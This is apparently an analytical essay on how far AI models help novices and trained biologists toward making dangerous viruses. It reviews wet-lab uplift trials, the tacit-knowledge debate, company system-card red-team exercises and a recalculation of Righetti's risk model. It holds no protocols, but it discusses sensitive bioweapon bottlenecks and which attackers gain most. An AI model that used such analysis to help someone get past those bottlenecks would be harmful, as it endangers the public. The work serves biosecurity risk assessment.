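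With groups this small, chance alone would produce a first-attempt gap at least that large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time. The researchers treat the exercise as a pilot for larger trials. They also helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed the difference between the groups. A novice working alone could not count on that help.

Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the task was too easy, since most people in the internet group managed it. The Active Site trial had the opposite problem. If nearly everyone succeeds without AI, there is little room for improvement, and if hardly anyone succeeds with it, there are too few successes to compare. A good test needs a level of difficulty between the two, and experts are evidently poor at guessing where that is. The Active Site organisers expected growing cells to be hard because people traditionally learn it from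 a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group taught themselves.

The staff's observations may be the most useful part of the Los Alamos work. In early sessions they tried a version of ChatGPT that could watch through a camera and talk, expecting beginners to prefer it to text. Volunteers found it distracting, and it kept telling them to press a red button on machines that had no red button. The text-based model used in the final trial largely avoided such mistakes, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the pilot, contrasts written tests, which reward a plausible account of the work, with work at the bench, where a slightly wrong instruction can waste hours.

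Romero-Severson and colleagues also recommend that researchers decide what kind of attacker to study before choosing the task. They pictured a lone individual, so they kept participants apart to stop them copying one another. Researchers worried about a group would want to let participants cooperate. Likewise, a study of a poorly equipped amateur should not provide expensive software or ideal materials.

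### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons proliferation, made the best-known case for scepticism in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). Drawing on the history of weapons programmes, she argues that money, materials and written instructions were not enough. Much of the necessary know-how belonged to particular people and teams, and was easily lost when people left or managers kept staff from working together. If organisations with trained scientists struggled, a beginner with a chatbot ought to do far worse.

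The inference is reasonable, but it depends on what the beginner is trying to do. Governments usually wanted reliable weapons in quantity, which requires expertise that a cruder attack might not. Her cases are also all organisations, whose difficulties included secrecy, rivalry and bad management. A person working alone would avoid bad management but would also have no colleagues to learn from.

Jia and colleagues at SecureBio published a direct reply in October 2026. They argue that "tacit knowledge" groups together skills that differ enormously in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it. Learning to carry out a procedure in the right order and on time, or to recognise common failures, takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to new conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose a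 failure that nobody has documented takes years. They accept that the need for this last kind of expert judgement is a real barrier, but claim that the simplest routes to harm do not require it.

They argue that ordinary laboratory skills are within reach, citing about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences awarded in the United States in 2022, about 7,500 students who enter the iGEM synthetic biology competition each year, and teenagers who have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. These figures show that large numbers of people can learn the skills, but they are weaker evidence that a person could learn them alone, because most students have teachers, working equipment and someone to tell them what went wrong.

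The Active Site trial tested people without those advantages. More than half of the internet group learned to grow human cells in eight weeks with no teacher, which supports SecureBio's estimate for basic skills. But only 18% of the same group assembled the DNA correctly and 12% produced the virus, which looks closer to the sceptics' prediction.

It is unclear whether the low figures reflect a lack of hands-on skill. Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the notebooks of participants in the AI group to see why so many had failed to assemble the DNA. Participants first had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set and a suitable way to join them, which anyone could do on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, so the bottleneck appeared to be practical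 skill.

But the notebooks show that many participants had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had a flawed plan. In their last attempts, 27 of them used a wrong combination, and four had the right pieces but the wrong method. The other 17, along with the 12 who succeeded, had a plan that could have worked. The 12 successes are therefore 41% of the 29 people with a workable plan, rather than 21% of 56.

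A language model should have been most useful for this part of the task, but the models often gave wrong advice. The trial is therefore weaker evidence for a barrier of tacit knowledge than it first seemed. Such a barrier may still exist, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed. Rodriguez and colleagues also note that the 31 might have failed at the bench even with a correct plan. People who worked out the right plan may have been more capable, so their 41% success rate may be too optimistic for everyone else.

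Both sides picture the same beginner, but they disagree about how many such people would fail even with correct advice. Someone who thinks about half would fail has much more reason to worry about better models than someone who thinks nearly all would. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, still lists limited tacit knowledge and experimental skill among the significant barriers for non-experts, and describes the evidence on laboratory tasks as mixed.

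Automation could eventually make the disagreement less important. *From Protocol to Pipette* raises the case of a novice who designs an experiment with AI and has trained staff or robots carry it out. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, Turner (2026) describes a step in that direction, a Shanghai laboratory called AutoDNA where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments. People built the system, prepared and restocked its supplies, and fixed some equipment failures. The demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, not living cells. Turner notes that the work does not show that a novice could use such a laboratory for anything dangerous. A novice who relied on one would also no longer be acting alone, and its operators would have a chance to refuse.

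### How closely the participants resembled an attacker

Volunteers in a supervised laboratory differ from a would-be attacker in many ways, and the differences push the results in different directions.

Some features of the study made the work easier than it would be in reality. Hong and colleagues supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to find. They simplified the DNA task and tested the stages separately, so nobody had to carry the product of one stage into the next. Participants in both groups also scored about 115 on the reasoning test, where the average is 100.

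Other conditions made the task harder. Participants could not study at home, send messages or post questions on a forum, and the 39 sessions totalled 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work. The organisers paid them by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, and participants attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average. They were committed to a temporary job, whereas a determined attacker might keep going for years. Romero-Severson and colleagues imagine someone with a 1% chance of giving up after each failure. Such a person would make about 100 attempts on average if none succeeded, and eight weeks in a shared laboratory cannot reproduce that persistence.

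Most of these conditions applied to both groups. They affect how often novices succeed, but they distort the measured uplift only if they change how much AI helps. The ban on outside help, for example, could have made AI look more useful than it is, because a real novice might have a knowledgeable friend and would then need a chatbot less. The effect of supplying the materials is harder to predict, because it removed a stage at which AI might have helped a great deal or hardly at all.

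Conditions that affected only the AI group distort the comparison more directly. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before they were randomly assigned to groups, and the AI group sent an average of 23 messages a day. Yet 40% of that group never uploaded a photograph, even though the models could interpret images and a picture of a failed experiment is an obvious thing to show them. More practised users might have got more from the same models. But heavier users were not significantly more successful at growing cells, so more time with a chatbot was evidently not enough by itself.

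The lack of safety filters gave AI an advantage, since the public versions of these models might have refused some requests. How much this mattered is uncertain. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, about 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards.

The age of the models is the trial's most serious limitation as a guide to the present. Participants started with systems such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only in the later part of the trial. Models from 2026 avoid several of the 2025 models' mistakes. Rodriguez and colleagues found that they also handle badly worded questions better, which should help beginners in particular.

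### Newer models and repeat trials

If every one of the 60 people who requested materials had received a correct plan, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people in the AI group would have assembled the DNA instead of 12. That is 32% of the group, compared with 18% of the internet group. An increase of this size is close to the most that better advice could have achieved on this one task. Better advice could therefore turn the 2025 result of no benefit into a substantial benefit, even if people acquired manual skill no faster.

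Tests of 2026 models working alone suggest that their advice is still imperfect when it requires judgement. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of real experiments in drug discovery and genomics and asked them to decide what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on the laboratory's actual decisions. The agents interpreted earlier results well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge but had not applied it. Choosing the next experiment in a research project is harder than helping a beginner through an established procedure, so the low scores are only partly reassuring. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks closer to what a beginner would need, such as interpreting the raw and often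 ambiguous results of routine experiments.

None of these tests has a novice do lab work, and a new trial that does takes a long time to organise. METR, which evaluates AI models and collaborated on the Active Site trial, published lessons from it. A team of four had worked on the project for more than a year, and developers released four new leading models while the trial was under way. The trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as developing a major biology benchmark, so METR considers skilled staff scarcer than money. It proposes running a trial about every six months, with cheaper tests of each new model in between.

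That schedule assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards after a worrying result, but a developer cannot take back a model whose weights anyone can download. METR also advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they are necessary. It warns that trials may understate what AI can do outside them, because participants learn slowly and other people can build more helpful tools around the same model. It says that the Active Site trial directly addressed only one threat model, the novice at the bench, and that studies of expert teams will be considerably harder to run.

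After learning the results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected little change if the study were repeated. Their median prediction was that 7% of an AI group would complete the core tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Those forecasts look low given the later reanalysis.

The forecasters also said that if 25% of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without it, their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of novices succeeded with AI, it would rise to 1.3%. A fivefold increase in novices' success would slightly more than double the estimated risk, and a tenfold increase would roughly quadruple it. This is about what would happen if a third of the risk grew in proportion to novices' laboratory skill and the other two-thirds came from people or accidents that the trial did not cover.

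## Skilled individuals and insiders

A trained biologist already has most of the basic laboratory skill that novices in the Active Site trial spent eight weeks trying to acquire. Such a person is more likely to fail for a narrower reason, such as needing a technique from a neighbouring field, having nobody to ask when an experiment keeps going wrong, or running out of time while working alone in the evenings. An insider who handles a dangerous agent every day may have none of these problems and may lack only the wish to hurt people.

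AI can do much more for a skilled individual who lacks one kind of expertise than for an insider who already has it. Suppose an attack has five steps, and a skilled individual has a 90% chance at four of them but only a 10% chance at the fifth, which belongs to a field they never studied. Their chance of completing the attack is about 7%. An insider with a 90% chance at all five steps has a 59% chance. An AI system that could bring anyone up to 90% on the fifth step would raise the skilled individual's chance from 7% to 59% and leave the insider's unchanged.

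The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* makes a similar distinction between experts in adjacent fields, who would use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, and experts in the exact field, who would mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. It treats insiders as a distinct risk because they can get around verification, authorisation and monitoring. Safeguards built into an AI model are also less effective against people who hardly need its help.

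Insiders have this advantage only in the work they do. Someone who has a pass to a secure building but trained in a different field has knowledge gaps like any other skilled individual, and AI could help fill them.

### The 2001 anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army biodefence researcher, had acted alone. He killed himself in 2008 as prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so the case never went to trial. In 2011, a National Research Council committee reviewed the scientific evidence and found that this evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

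If the FBI was right, Ivins already had nearly everything he needed. He had worked with anthrax for about two decades, kept the flask of spores to which investigators traced the material in the letters, and could work alone in a secure laboratory at night. A chatbot could have told him very little about anthrax that he did not know. His chance of producing the material was already close to 1, so AI could barely have increased it.

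AI might still have helped him with parts of an attack outside his specialty, which could have changed how much harm he did. But the FBI suggested that he wanted to revive support for a struggling anthrax vaccine programme, and a person with that motive may not want to kill as many people as possible. A chatbot could also have encouraged or discouraged him. Uplift trials do not measure either effect, because they give every participant the same goal.

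Arguments about AI and trained attackers often cite the 2001 anthrax letters. The letters are good evidence that a scientist might carry out an attack, but not that AI would help one do it. A microbiologist of similar ability who worked elsewhere would have lacked the spores and the secure laboratory, which a language model can't supply.

### The argument that expert uplift comes first

A forum essay from March 2026, written in response to the Active Site trial, argues that researchers are watching the wrong people, because those who already know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer will benefit first when a model gets better at biology. By the time a novice can complete a difficult laboratory project with AI, experts will have been using the same abilities for much longer. A company that waits for novices to succeed before it tightens its safeguards will therefore act too late. According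 to the essay, the greatest concern is people with some relevant expertise who are held back by a particular gap in their knowledge, equipment or procedure.

A hypothetical example shows why experts might benefit earlier than novices. Suppose a model's plan contains four mistakes, any one of which would ruin the attempt. An expert with a 90% chance of spotting and correcting each mistake ends up with a sound plan 66% of the time. A novice with a 20% chance of correcting each one ends up with a sound plan about once in 600 attempts. If a later model makes only one such mistake, the expert's chance of a sound plan rises to 90% and the novice's to 20%. The expert got most of the benefit from the weaker model. A trial of novices would have found almost no effect until the model's plans were nearly correct, and then a very large one.

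Some results suggest that skilled users gain more from AI. In OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4, now mainly of historical interest, access to the model raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten for biologists with doctorates and by 0.25 for students, though neither gain was statistically significant. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that users with more scientific expertise benefited more from Claude Mythos 5 in its chemistry tests. But the computer-based study by Scale AI and SecureBio found large gains among complete novices, so experts do not benefit most on every kind of task.

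Anthropic, at least, already uses experts as an early warning. One of its capability thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with only a basic technical background make known weapons. It asks specialists to rate a model's help from 0 to 4, and treats a median of 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time, as a sign that the model may have reached the threshold. Because Anthropic finds it hard to determine whether a model has reached the threshold, it has protected its recent Mythos models as though they had, without waiting for a novice to succeed. The essay's criticism applies better to a company that relies on novice trials alone.

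### Three hundred novices and a fifth of an expert

A commenter on the essay replied that novices matter more because there are so many of them. Suppose one person in a million would want to kill millions of people if given the opportunity. That would be 300 of the 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 of the 200,000 with doctorates in biology. Novices might then be more dangerous as a group, even though each one is much less likely to succeed.

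The essay's author agreed that hostile novices far outnumber hostile experts, but answered that timing still matters because a warning based on novices would come after experts had become dangerous. The author added that hostile experts clearly exist, citing the anthrax letters and the trained members of Aum Shinrikyo, and that an expert's attempt would do much more damage on average.

The commenter's figures imply 1,500 novices for every expert. If AI raises an expert's chance of success by ten percentage points, and every successful attack does the same harm, then novices add more total danger than experts as long as AI raises each novice's chance by more than about 1 in 15,000. If an expert's attack would do 100 times as much harm as a novice's, the break-even point is 1 in 150. The Active Site trial was far too small to detect a change of either size, so a null result from novices is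 only weak evidence against the argument from numbers.

The assumption about intent is easier to challenge. The calculation uses the same rate of murderous intent for biologists as for everyone else, but the true rate could be higher or lower. If Ivins was guilty, there has been one case where the calculation predicts 0.2, though a single case is weak evidence and the group of working biologists has turned over since. Someone set on an attack can also study biology first, which would make intent more common among trained biologists. Yet attacks by trained biologists are so rare that the true rate could be lower than one in a million.

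Comparing the general public with people who hold doctorates also leaves out everyone in between. Another commenter expected the main uplift in 2027 and 2028 to go to people with a bachelor's degree in biology or chemistry who are good at using the latest models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with basic university training may gain more than novices because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. American universities award enough biology degrees that this group numbers in the millions. If one in a million of them were willing to attack, the group would include a few potential attackers.

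The essay's warning is useful only if AI helps experts well before it helps beginners, leaving enough time for a company or government to respond. Expert uplift could serve as this warning even if no expert ever attacked anyone. Automated laboratories that beginners could use might shorten the interval to almost nothing. The essay's stronger claim, that expert uplift also matters more, requires a fair number of hostile experts or much more harm from each. The commenter is right about total danger only if AI gives beginners a small but real chance of completing every step and intent is about as common among them as he assumes. Someone could expect the first AI-assisted attack to come from an expert and most later ones to come from beginners without contradicting themselves.

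### What trained people have done with AI

The best evidence about trained users comes from system cards, in which companies describe their tests of a new model. In its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a trial in which biologists with doctorates, but no background in biological weapons or defence, had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for making a virus from synthetic DNA. Scientists had already published a method. Graders marked the protocols out of 96 and checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

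| Who wrote the protocol | Number of protocols | Average critical failures (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than six who had only the internet. A May 2026 review of uplift studies gives their fractional scores as 0.64 and 0.37, a 1.7-fold difference. It also reports a larger ratio, 1.97, for the older Opus 4.5, but that model's users made more critical errors, so the larger ratio doesn't mean it was more helpful. The ratio also depends on how well the control group does, and the earlier trial had its own control group and allowed four days rather than three.

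Nobody produced a complete protocol. The best one had two critical failures, and Anthropic's threshold for concern was an average below 1.8. All of these protocols would fail as written, so their value depends on whether the reader can find and correct the mistakes. A doctorate in biology was apparently not enough to do this. The model alone did about as well as the biologists did with its help, although five runs are too few for a close comparison.

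In a separate trial, Anthropic gave ten PhD biologists up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological attack. Outside experts judged no plan to be both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. They noticed that the model would elaborate on a participant's unworkable idea instead of challenging it.

More than a dozen specialists in virology or weapons defence also worked with the same model, and most reached a plan that they thought had only narrow gaps. Yet their median rating of its help was 2 out of 4, and none gave it a 4. Anthropic assumes that such experts can already devise credible plans, so it gives more weight to their ratings than to the quality of their plans. The model mostly saved the specialists time, whereas planning had been a bottleneck for the biologists from other fields.

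Several specialists reported that the model helped most where the user knew least. One of them cautioned that people may get this impression because they cannot recognise errors outside their own field. Both could be true, since AI may offer more help to people in an unfamiliar field even though they are less able to tell when it is wrong.

### Whether AI can replace the specialist

Later tests compared specialists with other biologists more directly. In a test of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic paired each of six biologists with an expert in using language models and asked each pair to design a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat every specialist team on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken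 40 to 95 working days without AI, and the teams finished in 16 hours.

The ranking is weak evidence that generalist teams are better, because they would take the top two places a fifth of the time even if specialist knowledge made no difference. The specialists' lack of a visible lead is more informative. When Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, with two specialist teams and three generalist ones, the specialists did marginally better. The graders could not reliably tell which plans came from which kind of team, though specialists caught some technical problems that the others missed, including a trade-off that the model had not mentioned.

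AI may therefore make a skilled individual from an adjacent field nearly as good as a specialist at planning, at least on a constructive task with an expert in language models at hand. That would greatly enlarge the group with enough knowledge to plan an attack. But the results were less impressive when the task was harmful. Anthropic's attack-planning trial for Mythos 5 had five teams, each with a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, with the least in acquisition and production, and every plan had critical gaps. In a trial with chemists, seven used the model and three had only the internet. The model gave the seven significant uplift, but their plans still faced problems of physics and scale that it could not solve.

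Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could not replace most kinds of world-class expertise, but called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It thought the model might now be able to replace such expertise in a few areas. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, about the publicly available version of Mythos 5, goes further and says that the model could give a malicious actor capabilities they could not find anywhere else.

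The newest results, from November 2026, show modest progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the Claude 5.2 system card on two research exercises, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. Each had 16 participants, and 13 in the first and 14 in the second said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders thought that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) had described Opus 5.5 as sharing several of Mythos 5.1's weaknesses. Still, no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and a team of specialists submitted the highest-rated one. Mowshowitz accepts the company's judgement but doubts that this kind of testing would give advance notice of a sudden jump in ability.

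When people say a task would have been impossible without AI, their claim is weaker than it sounds because they had not tried the task without it. Graders estimated the time saved by imagining the same work done another way. The expert panels are also small. Anthropic reported that, of the three chemists who rated Mythos 5.1, two compared it to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it 0 out of 4. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that Anthropic's decision about the model rests mostly on this sort of human testing. It is hard to know whether the decision would have been the same with different experts.

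### The missing laboratory trial

All these exercises ended with a document. The May 2026 review found no trial that measured how much AI helps experts, or even people with some experience, in a wet lab. That gap seems to remain, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still cites the Active Site trial of novices when discussing controlled laboratory evidence. It also describes junior researchers who successfully edited genes with help from the AI system CRISPR-GPT, but that demonstration does not show how they would have done without the system. Anthropic said in April that it was supporting longer studies of tacit knowledge and laboratory skill.

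Experts are much harder to study than novices. Active Site could recruit beginners and expect two randomly chosen groups to be roughly equal. A researcher three years past a doctorate and a professor with 20 years in virology are both experts, but one may be several times faster than the other. With only a few volunteers, chance could put most of the fast ones in the same group and hide any effect of AI. Experts' time is also expensive, and few can leave their jobs for eight weeks.

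The March essay proposes a crossover design, in which each expert does one task with only the internet and a different task of similar difficulty with AI. Half of them use AI first, to balance out the effects of order. Each person is then compared with themselves, so differences between people largely cancel out. One commenter thought that about 100 experts, randomly divided, would make the crossover unnecessary, but a crossover could need far fewer. If *ρ* is the share of the variation in results that comes from lasting differences between people, the numbers needed for equal precision are related by:

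*N*(crossover) = *N*(separate groups) × (1 − *ρ*) / 2

If 80% of the variation comes from such differences, ten experts in a crossover give as much information as 100 split between separate groups. This assumes that AI helps everyone by about the same amount and that the first task does not affect the second. The second assumption is doubtful in a laboratory, because someone who learns a technique from AI in the first week will still know it after losing access. Matching two tasks for difficulty is also hard, judging by how badly forecasters misjudged the tasks in the Active Site trial.

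A crossover would also need a suitable measure of success. Most experts will complete a routine procedure with or without AI, so their success rate has little room to rise. The essay suggests measuring how long they take, and gives the example of a trial showing that AI cuts the time for a standard task by 40% among researchers two to five years past their doctorates.

The effect of such a saving on an attack depends on whether the attacker is short of time. Suppose a skilled individual has time for five attempts at a difficult step before giving up, each with a 10% chance of success, which gives them a 41% chance overall. If AI makes each attempt 40% quicker, they can fit in eight, and their overall chance rises to 57% even though the model has not improved their technique. An insider who already knows how to do the step would finish sooner but would be no more likely to succeed.

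## How one risk estimate changes with the people it counts

Arguments about whether novices or experts are the greater danger depend on guesses about how many of each there are, how often they fail and how many want to attack. Righetti's 2025 model makes those guesses explicit. It estimates the yearly chance that a lone attacker or a group of up to five would make a known virus and start an epidemic that killed more than 10,000 people. It then estimates how far that chance would rise if AI systems became good at teaching laboratory work and planning attacks.

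The model divides potential attackers by education into people with PhDs in wet-lab biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else. Nearly everyone in the last two groups is a novice.

### The six parameters

For each group, the model multiplies six numbers:

*A* × *L* × *O* × *R* × *E* × *D* = expected deaths per year

*A* is the number of people in the group. Righetti starts from American degree statistics, discounts older graduates whose skills may be out of date, leaves out people who could not afford a laboratory, and scales the result up to the world. This gives about 150,000 PhDs (with a 90% range of 40,000 to 400,000), 20 million STEM graduates (10 to 40 million) and 200 million others (100 to 400 million).

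*L*, the share who could make the virus in a working laboratory if nobody interfered, depends heavily on how long people keep trying. Righetti estimated from past terrorist plots, expert forecasts, and data on diets and New Year's resolutions that half of attackers drop out each time the effort doubles in length. Of those who put in one month, about a third would last three months and 8% would last a year.

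Much of the evidence on skill comes from *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 46 biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters. The experts' median answers imply that 11% of PhDs and 1% of STEM graduates would succeed. Righetti chose 20% and 1% for the same groups. About 85% of the STEM graduates' successes would come from people who worked at it for at least six months, so an AI system that helped only the most patient novices would add few attackers. To make a large difference, it would have to help novices finish in three to six months.

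*O* is the share of those capable people who would also get past every obstacle outside the laboratory work, such as acquiring materials and escaping arrest. Righetti compared several kinds of difficult crime, including terrorist attempts to obtain unconventional weapons and 23 elaborate heists, of which only five failed. Anyone who has mastered the laboratory work is probably unusually able or determined, so the estimates for *O* are higher than they would be for a typical member of each group.

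*R* is the share who would spend at least a month of a given year trying to make such a weapon. *E* is the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic, and *D* is the number of people the epidemic would kill. Righetti bases *D* on natural epidemics and uses the same *E* and *D* for every group.

In the main AI scenario, AI raises the share of STEM graduates who can make a virus within three months by ten percentage points in a controlled trial. AI also helps them write attack plans that a panel of national security judges considers satisfactory. Righetti assumes that AI this capable would double the PhDs' success rate, and that better prospects would double novices' willingness to try. The table shows the values before and after AI help, with an arrow where they change.

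| Parameter | Wet-lab biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (*A*) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus (*L*) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would get past the other obstacles (*O*) | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million (*R*) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attack becomes an epidemic (*E*) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
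| Deaths in an epidemic (*D*) | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

Righetti keeps *O* the same even though AI helps with the planning, assuming that two effects cancel out. AI would improve people's plans, but it would also help less exceptional people get through the laboratory stage, and they would be more likely to fail later.

### The headline results

Righetti ran the model 100,000 times, drawing each parameter at random from its range. The chance of an epidemic rose from 0.15% a year (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%). Expected deaths rose from 2,000 a year (146 to 35,000) to 14,000 (about 1,200 to 305,000). The extra 12,000 deaths are equivalent to about $100 billion a year at the value the US government puts on preventing a death. In a scenario where AI or other tools also help attackers find more dangerous viruses, the chance rises to 1.3% a year and expected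 deaths to 52,000.

The number of people able to carry out an attack rises 11-fold, from 89,000 to 981,000, while the risk rises only sevenfold. The newly capable people are mostly novices, and the model assumes novices are less willing to attack than PhDs.

The published death figures are lower than the table suggests. A 0.15% chance of 2.5 million deaths comes to 3,750 deaths a year, but the published figure is 2,000. The published figures are medians, the middle results of the simulated runs, whereas "expected deaths" normally means the average. A few runs with enormous tolls raise the average without moving the median. If the results roughly follow a lognormal distribution, the skewed shape that Righetti uses for most of the inputs, the averages are about four times the published figures.

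### Which group poses the risk

Righetti does not publish each group's share of the risk before and after AI help, so the shares below are calculated here from the rounded entries in the table. For PhDs before AI help, for example, 150,000 × 0.20 × 0.65 × 0.0000003 × 0.20 gives a 0.117% chance of an epidemic each year.

| | PhDs | STEM graduates | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance before AI help | 0.117% | 0.031% | 0.010% | 0.16% |
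| Share of the risk before | 74% | 20% | 7% | |
| Yearly chance after AI help | 0.234% | 0.686% | 0.208% | 1.13% |
| Share of the risk after | 21% | 61% | 18% | |

With AI help, the PhDs' share of the risk falls from about three-quarters to a fifth, even though their own chance of causing an epidemic doubles. The two novice groups account for 88% of the increase in risk. There are 133 STEM graduates for every PhD, but before AI help a PhD is 500 times as likely to carry out an attack, so the PhDs are the greater danger. With AI help, a PhD is only about 45 times as likely, and the STEM graduates become the greater danger. In the risk chain model, weak attackers overtake strong ones in the same way when there are fewer steps.

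*O* is almost certainly a success rate, although Righetti's summary table labels it as the share who "would still be caught or stopped". In the detailed section on *O*, Righetti multiplies the number of capable people by 65%, 26% and 26% to find how many could complete an attack. Treating *O* as a success rate also gives totals of 0.16% and 1.13%, close to the published 0.15% and 1.05%. If the figures were failure rates, the second total would be 2.7%.

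Even on that reading, the PhDs' share would fall from 35% to 5% and the STEM graduates' share would rise from 49% to 73%. Other inconsistencies matter less. The detailed section gives novices a 50% success rate in its text but 26% in its table, and using 50% would lower the PhDs' share of the risk from 59% to 12%. The summary also rounds the laboratory success rate for everyone else up from 0.05% to 0.1%, which helps explain why its entries imply about 124,000 capable people before AI help instead of the published 89,000.

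### Changing one assumption at a time

In the model, AI makes an epidemic about seven times as likely, and novices become the main source of the risk. The next table, also calculated from the rounded entries, shows how changing one assumption affects both results.

| Assumption changed | Chance before | Chance after | Increase | PhDs' share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16% | 1.13% | 7.1-fold | 21% |
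| No novice gains skill | 0.16% | 0.32% | 2.0-fold | 74% |
| Only PhDs gain anything | 0.16% | 0.28% | 1.7-fold | 85% |
| Novices are ten times less willing to attack | 0.12% | 0.32% | 2.7-fold | 72% |
| PhDs are only as willing as STEM graduates were before AI | 0.05% | 0.92% | 17-fold | 3% |

In the second row, novices become more willing to attack but no more skilled, and in the third, neither their willingness nor their skill increases. Each of the first three changes makes PhDs the largest source of risk again and reduces the sevenfold increase to threefold or less. If the PhDs gained nothing and Righetti's other assumptions held, the chance after AI help would still be 1.0%. The headline estimate therefore depends almost entirely on novices.

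Better trials could show whether the first two changes are realistic, because both concern how AI affects people's skill. Those trials wouldn't test the third change, which concerns novices' willingness to attack. If novices were ten times less willing, PhDs would still pose most of the risk, even if AI taught novices as much as Righetti assumes and a trial showed the full ten-point gain.

The last row shows how much the estimates also depend on the PhDs' willingness to attack. Someone who thinks biologists are no more inclined to attack than other graduates should estimate a lower risk today and a much larger effect from AI.

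The added risk is not negligible even when the conclusion about who poses it is reversed. Scaled to the published death figures, the three smaller increases would add roughly 1,500 to 2,500 deaths a year instead of 12,000. Righetti compares the estimate with OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which includes the death or grave injury of thousands of people. A company could reasonably want safeguards in either case, but would need to design them for different users.

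### How many novices would try

Dividing novices' willingness by about four, rather than ten, is enough to change the verdict, because the PhDs' share then equals that of both novice groups combined. Righetti's 90% range for STEM graduates runs from 0.003 to 0.3 per million, or ten times below the central estimate to ten times above it, so both verdicts fall within the stated uncertainty.

The historical record suggests a lower figure. At 0.03 per million a year, 20 million STEM graduates would produce about 18 serious attempts in 30 years. A review of past cases done for Righetti found about two people with such degrees who might have pursued an epidemic weapon if they had been able to. Some people may have tried for a month and given up unnoticed, but it would take many such people to explain the difference.

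Another comparison, with plots to assassinate American presidents, seems to contain a mistake. The main text gives a rate of 32 plots per 400 million person-years (a person-year is one adult living for one year), or about 0.1 per million. The appendix gives one plot per 400 million, or 0.0025 per million. The appendix must be right, because the 32 plots took place over nearly 80 years in a country with an average of about 175 million adults.

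The appendix also concludes that one person in a billion would seriously pursue such an attack in a given year. That is one-thirtieth of the model's rate for STEM graduates. It may be left over from an earlier draft, since the same passage mentions survey responses that Righetti was still collecting. If both novice groups were 30 times less willing than in the model, the chance of an epidemic after AI help would be 0.26% a year, and PhDs would account for 89% of that risk.

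The true rate could also be higher. Police do not always publicise the plots they stop. For one toxin, the public record shows about one American case every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it. Terrorism comes in waves, and a well-publicised attack could inspire imitators. Some participants in the survey by Williams and colleagues gave rates so high that Righetti suspected they had misread the question.

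Transformer points out that the average American mass shooter has no particular expertise or access to resources. This is consistent with the model, which implies that before AI help about 2.6 people a year worldwide would make a serious attempt, and 98% of them would be novices. PhDs still pose most of the risk at that stage because the novices who try nearly always fail. Whether AI changes this depends on both how many hostile novices there are and how much they learn from it.

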